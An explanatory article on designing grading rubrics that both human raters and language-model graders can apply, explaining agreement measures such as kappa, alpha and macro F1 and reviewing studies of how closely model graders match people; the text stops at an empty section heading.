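# Writing rubrics that serve both human raters and model graders

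## What is a grading rubric, and how is agreement between graders measured?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with instructions for scoring the work against them. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Social scientists use a similar document, the codebook, to sort news reports or interview answers into categories, and reviewers at online platforms apply content policies to posts. Until recently, people applied nearly all of these documents. Now many are given to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which scores the work in a person's place. Such a model is a *model grader* (also called an "LLM judge" or "autorater" in research papers), and a person who does the same job is a *human rater*.

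*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of large-scale data labelling, notes that experts spent decades writing codebooks for human annotators and now increasingly write them for models. It leaves open whether one codebook can serve both. Working on that question requires knowing what goes into a rubric and what it means for two graders to agree.

### The parts of a rubric

Brookhart (2018), in *Appropriate Criteria*, a review of rubrics in higher education, writes that a rubric has two essential parts: criteria to look for in the work, and descriptions of the work at each level of quality. In an invented example, an electronics shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, and a customer asks to return headphones bought 40 days ago. A grader has to score the shop assistant's reply.

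| Criterion | Weight | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the return limit correctly | 3 | Gives a wrong limit, or none | Says the return is too late, without the number of days | Says the limit is 30 days and has passed |
| Tells the customer what to do next | 1 | Offers nothing | Offers something vague, such as "contact us" | Names a specific step |
| Is courteous | 1 | Rude | Neutral | Friendly |

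The first two rows describe what a reply at each level contains. The third row has only labels, so graders must decide for themselves where "neutral" ends and "friendly" begins. Brookhart calls a scale of bare labels or numbers a rating scale and a list of yes/no items a checklist, and reserves "rubric" for tools that describe each level. AI researchers use the word more loosely, and many of the rubrics in their papers are checklists by Brookhart's definition.

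Many rubrics also have anchor examples, which are sample answers with their correct scores. One for the shop might be: "Good news! You have 60 days to return them, so just bring them to any branch with your receipt." It scores 0 for the limit, 2 for the next step and 2 for courtesy. From this example, a grader can tell that warmth and practical detail earn no points on the first criterion if the number of days is wrong.

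The last part is the aggregation rule, which combines the separate scores into one. With the weights in the table, the 60-day reply gets (3 × 0) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 2) = 4 points out of a possible 10, or 0.40. Without the weights, it gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67. If a zero on any criterion fails the whole reply, it fails. The criterion scores are the same in all three cases, so the verdict can depend heavily on a line of the rubric that graders barely notice.

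Researchers have tried several such rules. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the weights of the yes/no criteria that a response meets and divides by the total weight of all the criteria. "Essential" items have a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. The paper also tests a version without arithmetic, in which the model grader gets the whole list and returns a single overall rating. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious rule for comparing essays, counting one as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule requires no weights, but it leaves many pairs of essays without a winner.

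### Types of rubric

The shop's rubric is *analytic*, meaning it has a separate score for each criterion. With a *holistic* rubric, the grader weighs everything at once and gives one overall score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for the reply's quality. Brookhart finds that holistic rubrics are quicker and less tiring to use because they require only one decision, while analytic rubrics give students better feedback. Someone checking a grader's work also can't tell from a low holistic score whether the problem was the wrong limit or the rude tone.

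Rubrics also differ in whether they can be reused. The shop's rubric is *prompt-specific*, because its first criterion contains the answer to one question. A *general* rubric would replace that criterion with "states the shop's policy accurately" and would work for thousands of customer questions, but each grader would have to know the policy or look it up. Brookhart gives a similar example for an essay on a fictional character, where the general rubric has "used relevant textual evidence" and the prompt-specific one lists the passages the student should have found.

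A rubric with general wording can lead a grader to reward incorrect answers. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that calls for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A model grader using that rubric may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the actual window is 30 days. The paper therefore treats a rubric as a measurement specification, and the same model with two different rubrics as, in effect, two different graders.

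The two distinctions are independent, though some combinations are rare. Of the 43 true rubrics in Brookhart's review, 35 were general and analytic, and only three were task-specific. Prompt-specific rubrics have become much more prominent in AI evaluation, partly because a language model can draft them in bulk. Gunjal and colleagues had models write a separate list of 7 to 20 criteria for each of tens of thousands of prompts.

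### Where rubrics are used

One use of rubrics is in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. In content moderation, platforms write policies for frontline reviewers to apply with as little personal judgement as possible. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe such policies in *CoPE* and train a small model to apply them directly. Social-science coding can require fine distinctions. The codebook in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) classifies a hunger strike as a threat when the striker announces it, a protest when he carries it out and yielding when he ends it. In preference labelling, a grader reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, sometimes with a rubric that defines "better". Developers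 also use rubric scores as rewards when they train models.

### Measuring agreement

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders in medicine, lists nine commonly used measures of agreement. The same set of scores can show good agreement on one measure and poor agreement on another.

The simplest is *percent agreement*, the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. Say that a human rater and a model grader each pass or fail 100 of the shop assistant's replies:

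| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Human fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 replies, so percent agreement is 80%. But both graders pass most replies, and two graders who pass most replies will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

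Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each passed replies at random, at their usual rate. Both would pass a reply with probability 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.6396 and both would fail it with probability 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.0396, for a total of 0.679. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679), or about 0.38. Although the graders agree on 80% of replies, their agreement is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

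A common scale calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". In a 2012 guide for medical researchers, McHugh argues that these labels are far too generous and that anything below 0.60 is inadequate. McHugh also questions kappa's correction for chance, because it assumes that graders guess on every item, independently of one another, and trained graders do neither. In one laboratory comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal samples, percent agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. McHugh concludes that a laboratory director could not tell from kappa alone whether there was a problem, and recommends calculating both kappa and percent agreement.

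Percent agreement and kappa differ most when one label dominates. If two graders each fail 5 replies out of 100 and never fail the same one, they agree on 90% of the replies, but kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers interpret such results in opposite ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement beside kappa because a lopsided set of labels can lower kappa even when graders nearly always match. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which compared three model graders and found an average kappa of 0.118, treats the high percent agreement on one of its categories as misleading. The right interpretation seems to depend on the purpose of the grading. If the purpose is to catch rare bad replies, the low kappa matters more than the high percent agreement, because the graders never catch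 the same ones.

Kappa in its basic form is for two graders and treats every mismatch alike. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of graders and with missing scores, and it can allow for the size of a disagreement. The version for numerical scales squares the difference between scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative when graders disagree systematically. For the 100 shop replies, with two graders and two labels, alpha is also about 0.38.

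*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two graders agree on the order of answers, regardless of the scores themselves. It is the number of pairs of answers that both graders rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs (a common variant adjusts for ties). If a human rater gives three replies 5, 4 and 2 and a model grader gives them 3, 2 and 1, they never agree on a score, but tau is a perfect 1. Huynh and colleagues chose tau because model graders often use a narrower range of scores than people do, or score higher or lower overall. Tau suits a benchmark, which mostly needs a ranking, but it would be a poor choice for a platform that removes every post above a fixed score.

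The last measure, *macro F1*, comes from machine learning and takes one set of labels as the answer key. For each category, F1 combines the share of the grader's labels in that category that are correct with the share of the category's true members that the grader found. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. With the human rater's labels as the key, the model grader in the shop example has an F1 of 0.875 on passes and 0.50 on fails, which gives a macro F1 of 0.69. He and colleagues use the measure for their political events, which fall into 15 categories of unequal size. Macro F1 is less suitable when the key is itself a matter of opinion. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that on subjective tasks F1 gives little insight compared with measures of reliability, because it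 treats the median expert's label as the truth, however much the experts disagree.

### Agreeing and being right

*Reliability* is the degree to which graders, or repeated runs of one grader, give the same scores. *Validity* is the degree to which the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from the social sciences and tie it to two kinds of error. Random errors reduce reliability by making scores vary unpredictably, while systematic errors reduce validity by pushing scores in the same direction every time.

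A single grader, human or model, may score the same item differently each time. McHugh cites a study of bone X-rays in which the consistency of individual readers ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures this consistency in model graders by running each one three times on the same items and computing alpha across the runs.

Validity is harder to establish, and no agreement statistic can show it. Two graders with a vague rubric and no copy of the shop's policy may both pass the 60-day reply, in which case they agree but are both wrong. McHugh's guide seems mistaken when it interprets percent agreement as the percentage of data that are correct. That would follow only if graders never made the same mistake, and a flawed rubric can easily cause them to.

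Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a perfectly steady but useless grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven model graders on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style or length, while others changed what it asserted, for example from "this basin" to "all basins". Human annotators confirmed the direction of the changes in meaning. In a comparison restricted to high stability, the graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones, so a test of consistency alone would have passed them.

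### Why people are the yardstick

Although agreement does not prove validity, researchers judge model graders by their agreement with people because open-ended answers rarely come with a key. McHugh quotes Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, as writing that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". Researchers therefore rely instead on what Chehbouni and colleagues call convergent validity, which means that a new measure gains credit if it tracks an established one. Here, the established measure is human judgement.

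People also disagree with one another, so *human-model agreement* is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same task. Human agreement varies widely. Brookhart's review includes a rubric for student speeches with a kappa of 0.92 and one for the introductions of psychology papers with a kappa of 0.33. A model grader with a kappa of 0.40 against a human rater would fall far short of human agreement on the first task and roughly match it on the second. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for a set of questions about culture. The correlation between model graders and people was 0.418, which looks weak, but the correlation between people was only 0.474, so the models reached 88% of the human level. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses human agreement to set a pass mark. Its human raters had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and a model grader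 counts as human-like if its own average is within one standard deviation of that.

A model's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another should be measured against the same kind of target before they are compared. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The model grader's alpha against the students' median score was 0.28, while the students' alpha with one another was 0.23, so the model appeared to agree with the students better than they agreed with each other. But a median of nine ratings is easier to match than any single student's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. When each student was compared with the median of the other eight, the students' alpha rose to 0.40. That was 0.12 higher than the model's, although the difference was not statistically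 significant with so few items. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) avoids the pooled target by adding the model to the group of annotators and computing alpha for the mixed group.

The human standard is also not always a good one. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found vague instructions, missing examples and criteria that researchers often left undefined. Later studies also changed the instructions. For SummEval, a widely used set of news summaries with human ratings, people scored five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Researchers who later tested model graders on it used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, had the model score summaries singly or in pairs, and in some cases replaced or left out the definition of fluency. The agreement figures from those studies therefore partly reflect differences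 between the rubric people used and the one given to the model.

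## How closely do models and people agree when they use the same rubric?

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has one of the largest collections of expert-written criteria. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 different criteria. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a dangerous statement lowers a reply's score. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. These cover behaviour that several physicians agreed was important, such as telling someone with an emergency to seek care at once.

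HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its model grader. To check it, Arora and colleagues had physicians mark whether replies met the consensus criteria, then compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with theirs. The macro F1 was 0.71. They also scored individual physicians against other physicians. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes and ranked above the bottom third in all seven. On these criteria, it agrees with physicians about as well as a typical physician does. The check did not cover the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

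A typical physician is not a very demanding standard, because physicians often disagree about HealthBench replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) splits the variation in their met/not-met labels into parts. The choice of criterion accounts for 15.8% of it and the identity of the physician for only 2.4%. The other 81.8% is specific to the particular case. Differences in how strict physicians are, which training might correct, are therefore not the main problem. Physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the middling ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplies the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty makes no measurable difference. These categories explain little of the overall variation, however.

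Disagreement of this kind limits how well any grader can score. Suppose two physicians label every reply and split on 20% of them. A grader can match both physicians on the other 80%, but on the split replies it matches exactly one of them, whatever it answers. Its average agreement with the individual physicians therefore can't exceed 90%, or in general 1 − d/2, where d is the share of items on which the two differ. The physicians agree with each other on only 80%, so a grader that matches human-human agreement can still have room to improve.

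### Yes/no criteria in three recent benchmarks

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured model-human and human-human agreement on the same items. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or failing to say that they are machines. Its main grader is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a first check, six annotators, working in pairs, judged whether each of 90 replies violated the requirement being tested. Claude agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The 0.05 difference in kappa means little, because each pair shared only 30 replies and kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 between pairs.

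In a second check, annotators and models used the same rubric text to grade 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine requirements. Kappa between annotators was 0.73. Kappa between the annotators and each model was 0.65 for Claude, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. All three models date from 2026, so their age does not explain the differences.

In the first check the two annotators split on 10 of the 90 replies, so the ceiling on any grader's agreement with them was 94.4%. Claude's 86.7% agreement implies that it contradicted both people on 7 of the 80 replies they agreed on. In the second check it contradicted both on 20 of 156. Disagreement between the annotators can't easily explain these cases, which are more common than one might expect from the similar-looking kappas.

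Two features of this study also make high agreement more likely. The annotators belonged to the research group, so they may have shared an understanding of the requirements that outsiders would lack. Huang and colleagues also revised the rubric repeatedly until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement, so the wording suits Claude in particular. Gemini did not have that advantage, but it still did as well as Claude in the first check, with a kappa of 0.72, and worse in the second.

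The three graders ranked the benchmark's entries similarly despite imperfect agreement on single replies. Across almost 90,000 items that all three scored, kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, while the correlations between their rankings were at least 0.96. The violation rates varied much more by grader. GPT-5.4 gave every entry a higher rate than Claude did, by between 2.1 and 12.8 percentage points. Any of the three graders could therefore be used to choose the best-behaved chatbot, but whether a chatbot exceeds a maximum violation rate could depend on the grader.

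*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used a newer grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was still among the three highest-scoring models in the study's runs of November and early December 2026. The benchmark tests AI agents, which are models that can act on files and applications, on 100 everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6.1 Sol grades 90 of the tasks on short true/false criteria. Annotators graded 290 of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. Of these, 278 had a consensus label, which was the majority label or, where only one person had graded the decision, that person's label. The model's verdicts matched the consensus label 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.75).

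That kappa of 0.75 is slightly higher than the one for EUDAIMONIA, but some of the human labels used to calculate it are majority labels, which are easier to match than one person's. Because GPT-6.1 Sol was compared only with the consensus, the kappa doesn't show whether the model differs from people more than they differ from one another.

Agreement on single criteria may also be a poor guide to agreement on whole tasks. In ShellBench, an attempt passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has seven or eight. If a grader matched people on 90% of criteria and its errors were independent, it would match them on all eight criteria of a task only 43% of the time. Its pass-or-fail verdict would match more often, because an attempt that people fail on three criteria still fails if the grader wrongly passes one of them. But a single criterion can decide the verdict. On the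 restaurant task, 518 of 846 attempts failed solely because they did not name the required source files. Koc and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on whole tasks, so the effect of grader errors on the published pass rates is unknown.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria about facts. Research agents write long reports, which are checked against a hidden list of relationships between topics that a model drew from Wikipedia. Three model graders judged 3,695 criteria across 12 reports as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Human-reviewed labels served as the answer key.

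| Model grader | Macro F1, two categories | Macro F1, three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

The two-category column counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". All three graders agree better with the labels on that scale, and ResearchRubrics, an earlier benchmark, reports the same trend. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025 and the other two in 2026, so newer models don't necessarily agree better with people. As with ShellBench, a single set of labels serves as the ground truth, so an F1 of 0.893 doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed about the same reports.

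Huang, Yan and colleagues also compared scores for whole reports with ratings from three experts, who scored 72 reports from 1 to 10. They held the model's verdicts on the criteria fixed and changed only the aggregation rule. The plain share of satisfied criteria had an average rank correlation of 0.597 with the experts' ratings of overall quality. A rule that rewarded both wide coverage and the pursuit of connected facts raised the correlation to 0.833. So a model can agree closely with people on every criterion and still produce a total that experts would dispute, if the rubric combines the criteria differently than they would.

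### Strict graders and lenient graders

Agreement is far lower in a study of research plans, and nearly all the errors go in the same direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write plans for machine learning projects. A language model extracted ten criteria for each research goal from published papers. For 100 goals, 25 experts, three per goal, compared the trained model's plans with the original model's and marked which criteria the plans met. Three models from 2025 did the same. The three models' verdicts on the trained model's plans compare with the experts' majority as follows.

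| Model grader | Agreement | Kappa | Share of experts' passes that it passed | Share of experts' fails that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 0.17 | 45.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.0% | 0.13 | 34.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 39.7% | 0.10 | 29.3% | 95.0% |

The models almost never passed anything the experts had failed, but they failed more than half of what the experts had passed. The pattern was the same for the original model's plans.

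Part of this strictness comes from the instructions. For each criterion, the model graders had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws" and "cost and effort efficient", and a single violation meant a fail. The experts tended to pass a criterion even if the plan addressed it imperfectly, so the two groups used the same criteria but, in effect, different pass marks. The table is therefore weak evidence that models are inherently harsher than people, and better evidence that a rubric needs to say how fully a plan must meet each criterion to pass.

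A strict grader can still put two plans in the right order if it is equally strict with both. When Goel and colleagues asked which of two plans was better overall, GPT-5-Thinking, the strictest of the three models on individual criteria, agreed most with the experts' majority, matching it 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44). Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 73.9% of the time (kappa 0.27) and Claude 4 Sonnet 50.0% (kappa 0.08).

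Even 0.44 looks low compared with the figures for EUDAIMONIA, but the experts may have been an unreliable standard. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their individual judgements, but all three experts on a goal agreed in only 33 cases, 31 of them in favour of the trained model. Three people voting independently, each with a 70% chance of choosing the trained model, would be unanimous on about 37 goals out of 100. Ties may explain part of the shortfall. Still, the experts seem to have agreed on particular plans little more often than they would by chance, given their general preference for the trained model, so no grader could reliably match their majority vote.

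In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol's errors lean towards leniency when measured as rates, although it made slightly more harsh errors than lenient ones. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that people had passed (8%). These rates depend on the sample, because Koc and colleagues deliberately drew set numbers of the model's passes and fails, and the real leniency rate could be considerably higher than 16%. People disagreed with 6% of the model's passes and 20% of its fails. If those proportions held but 90% of all its verdicts were passes, instead of the 71% in the sample, it would pass about 40% of the criteria that people would fail and fail only about 2% of those that people would pass.

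These results don't support a general rule that models are stricter or more lenient than people. The studies differ in how old their model graders are, the kind of work graded and, probably most importantly, the threshold for a pass. Even in EUDAIMONIA, where the rubric and replies are the same for every grader, GPT-5.4 is stricter than Claude on every entry, and Gemini is more lenient than Claude on 24 of 29. A team that swaps one grader for another would have to check again whether its grader is too strict or too lenient.

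### Criteria that models and people read differently

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label whether answers met each of six criteria: two "hard" criteria for mandatory constraints and four "soft" criteria for quality. Human auditors checked 600 of these labels and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by the importance of each criterion. When 50 pairs of answers were compared by total score, the auditors and GPT-4o preferred the same answer in 96% of cases. Most disagreements were about soft qualities, such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and few were about facts or explicit constraints.

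The overall figure probably overstates how closely GPT-4o agrees with people. Half of the benchmark's answers are "full-score" or "low-score" responses, clear examples of success and failure that are easy for any grader. The weighting can also hide disagreement on criteria with low weights. The pattern of disagreements is more informative than the 90.9%, and it is consistent with the results of the study of research plans. In that study, the three models agreed with one another fairly well on whether a plan handled everything a criterion asked for (kappa of about 0.57 to 0.63), but much less on whether its rationale was well justified or whether it had overlooked flaws (at most about 0.35).

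The second check in EUDAIMONIA suggests that models do not always fail on judgements that people find subjective. The table gives percent agreement for five of its nine requirements.

| The reply must not... | Human-human | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a personal life | 95.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Imitate casual human speech | 75.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
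| Defer to a user who is wrong | 80.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Flatter the user | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Use hooks to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |

The two annotators usually agreed about flattery, but all three models did badly on it. Claude contradicted the annotators on 5 of the 18 replies where they agreed. The annotators split more often on casual speech, yet Claude matched them on 14 of the 15 replies where they agreed. Each requirement had only 20 replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but human disagreement is clearly a poor guide to where a model will go wrong.

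The three models also agreed with one another about flattery, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 across the whole benchmark, so adding more model graders and taking a vote would not have fixed the problem. Huang, Zhu and colleagues say the difficulty is deciding whether praise exceeds what the user's message deserves. "Complete" and "specific" also require the grader to decide how much is enough. Checking whether a reply includes a claim to have had a childhood doesn't require that kind of judgment.

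A high overall agreement rate can hide weaker agreement on safety criteria. In ShellBench, these criteria check that an agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step, such as revealing private information in an email. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with people on 91 of 101 safety decisions and 159 of 177 correctness decisions, or about 90% in both cases. But people failed only 13 of the safety criteria, so much of the agreement on safety could have occurred by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.61 for safety, compared with 0.78 for correctness. People overturned 7 of the model's 17 safety fails, and the model passed 3 of the 13 criteria that people had failed. These counts are too small to give a precise error rate, but they are a reason not to rely on average agreement for the most important criteria.

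### Whether research conclusions survive the swap

Social scientists use the scores as data for further analysis. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept, such as negative campaigning or support for gun control, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three, all doctoral students, each labelled every text independently, as did 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. People and models used identical codebooks.

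In the seven studies where people agreed better, the average human-human alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven studies, human-human alpha was 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. Both kinds of alpha compare individual raters, so the models don't get the advantage of being compared with pooled human ratings.

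Models and people also tended to have trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the third human about 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Subject specialists also agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. This is good evidence that part of what looks like model error comes from unclear texts or unclear codebooks.

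Nakamura and colleagues tested the role of the codebook by revising it for one concept, whether a speaker is discussing an adversary's domestic politics. After they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human-human alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Alpha for several recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

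The paper's claim that people and models are "observationally equivalent" depends on a rather low level of human agreement. The three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked. A trained team would probably have agreed more. For the concept of emotive rhetoric, human-human alpha was slightly below zero, so matching people on that task means little. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped to draft the codebooks. A further test using three codebooks from other researchers weakens both objections. In the study of political manifestos, for instance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had 0.45 with one another. The alternative annotator test formalizes this kind of comparison by checking whether a model fits in with a panel at least as well as one of its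 members does.

The replications compare labels on samples of 100 texts, so they don't establish that the 14 studies' published conclusions would hold with a different rater. Those conclusions depend on how the labels relate to something else. Suppose a study tests whether one party campaigns more negatively than another, and a model agrees with people on 90% of speeches. The result would barely change if the model's errors fell evenly on both parties, but if most fell on one party's speeches, they could create or erase a difference between the parties, even though average alpha would look the same.

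The paper proposes reporting a range instead of a single estimate. Researchers mark the texts for which more than one label is defensible, then calculate the result twice, once with all of those texts labelled 0 and once with all of them labelled 1. If 300 of 1,000 speeches are clearly "negative" under the codebook and another 100 are ambiguous, the share of negative speeches is between 30% and 40%. A conclusion that holds across the whole range does not depend on who labels the ambiguous texts. The range assumes that the labels on the clear texts are correct, and that assumption fails if people and models make the same error on them.

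## Why can a person and a model read the same rubric differently?

The annotators for EUDAIMONIA usually agreed about flattery, but all three model graders did much worse with the same written rule. The annotators may have shared an understanding of flattery that nobody wrote down. Or the models may have applied a general notion of flattery learned in training instead of the rule in the prompt.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Writers can add what a rubric leaves out, but more text may not help much if the grader gives too little weight to the text already there.

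### What human raters know that the rubric omits

Dunivin (2024), in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, adapted a codebook about how *The New York Times* has portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. The codebook has nine codes, or categories a passage can belong to. Human coders had revised the definitions over several rounds until the coders agreed well with one another.

One code, "Academic Repute", was for passages in which Du Bois appears because an academic mentioned him. It worked for people, but GPT-4 consistently took it to mean Du Bois's own standing as an academic. Dunivin tried many rewordings without success. Changing the code's title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" fixed the problem, even with the original description.

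Dunivin attributes the difference to what human coders know beyond the written codebook. They help to write it, discuss hard passages with colleagues and get spoken instructions, while a model has only the text. Revising the codebook for GPT-4 revealed several things the coders had understood but never written down.

Missing information probably doesn't fully explain the problem with "Academic Repute". A new title helped even when the description stayed the same, so the old title seems to have conflicted with the definition. Something similar happened with "Social/Political Activism". GPT-4 did not count social critique as activism, even when the definition included it, and Dunivin changed "Activism" to "Advocacy".

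GPT-4 still disagreed with some of the human-derived labels after the titles changed. On 111 test passages, its kappa with those labels was 0.63 for "Out of the Mouth of Academics" but only 0.30 for the parallel code about activists, which applied to just 11 passages. Dunivin gives no kappa for the old titles, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about content moderation. Traditionally, annotators test a draft policy on invented cases, report ambiguities and discuss difficult cases. Their labels then train a classifier, which learns from thousands of human decisions. Those decisions include whatever the annotators understood but the policy omitted, and individual mistakes partly cancel out. If a platform pastes the policy into a model's prompt instead, it loses those labels, and the prompt has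 to convey everything the policy intends.

The argument is plausible, but the paper's experiment tests only how a model responds to changes in a policy's wording. GPT-4o-mini sorted playlist requests from a music platform into "not violating" and five kinds of violation. Its accuracy was 0.789 with a version of the policy that had altered punctuation and 0.790 with a more concise version, yet the two versions led to different labels for some of the same requests. The model is clearly sensitive to wording, but the experiment does not compare it with human raters who lacked the usual discussion and training.

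Comparing trained and untrained people tests the effect of training more directly. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so training may not account for the whole gap, but it is a large gap between people, with no model involved.

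Tai and Li also found a conflict in the codebook. One clarification treats statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but elsewhere the codebook allows a speaker to claim or share credit for future actions. A sentence that credits a government with a future achievement therefore fits two categories. Trained coders may have settled such cases among themselves. Using the codebook, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 70 statements as descriptive, 29 of which humans had labelled differently.

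Tai and Li then rewrote the rule so that a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. Macro F1 on new statements rose from 0.651 to 0.679. The gain was small, so most of the model's errors must have had other causes. A further revision, based on the errors of a second model, Gemma-4-31B, raised Gemma's F1 on shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Wording that helps one model apply a rule can apparently make another apply it less accurately.

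Some of a model's apparent misreadings are errors in the human labels. In data labeled with a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li found near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Some were labeled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on armed groups, so no consistent reading of the codebook could reproduce both labels.

Exam boards have long known that human graders also need more than a written standard. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. They had a sample solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Rubrics narrow such differences, but graders still interpret the same criteria differently. High-stakes exams therefore add calibration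 on shared scripts, hidden scripts with known scores, independent double marking and a procedure for settling disputes, none of which a model gets when it receives only the rubric.

If unwritten knowledge matters, the gap between people and models should shrink when the people lack it too. The 14 political science replications fit that prediction. Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed them from the articles, and neither their coders nor the models had access to the original coders' private conventions. The three untrained coders agreed with the models about as well as with one another. This evidence is suggestive, because the replications did not include trained coders for comparison.

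### Four ways to test whether a grader follows the definition

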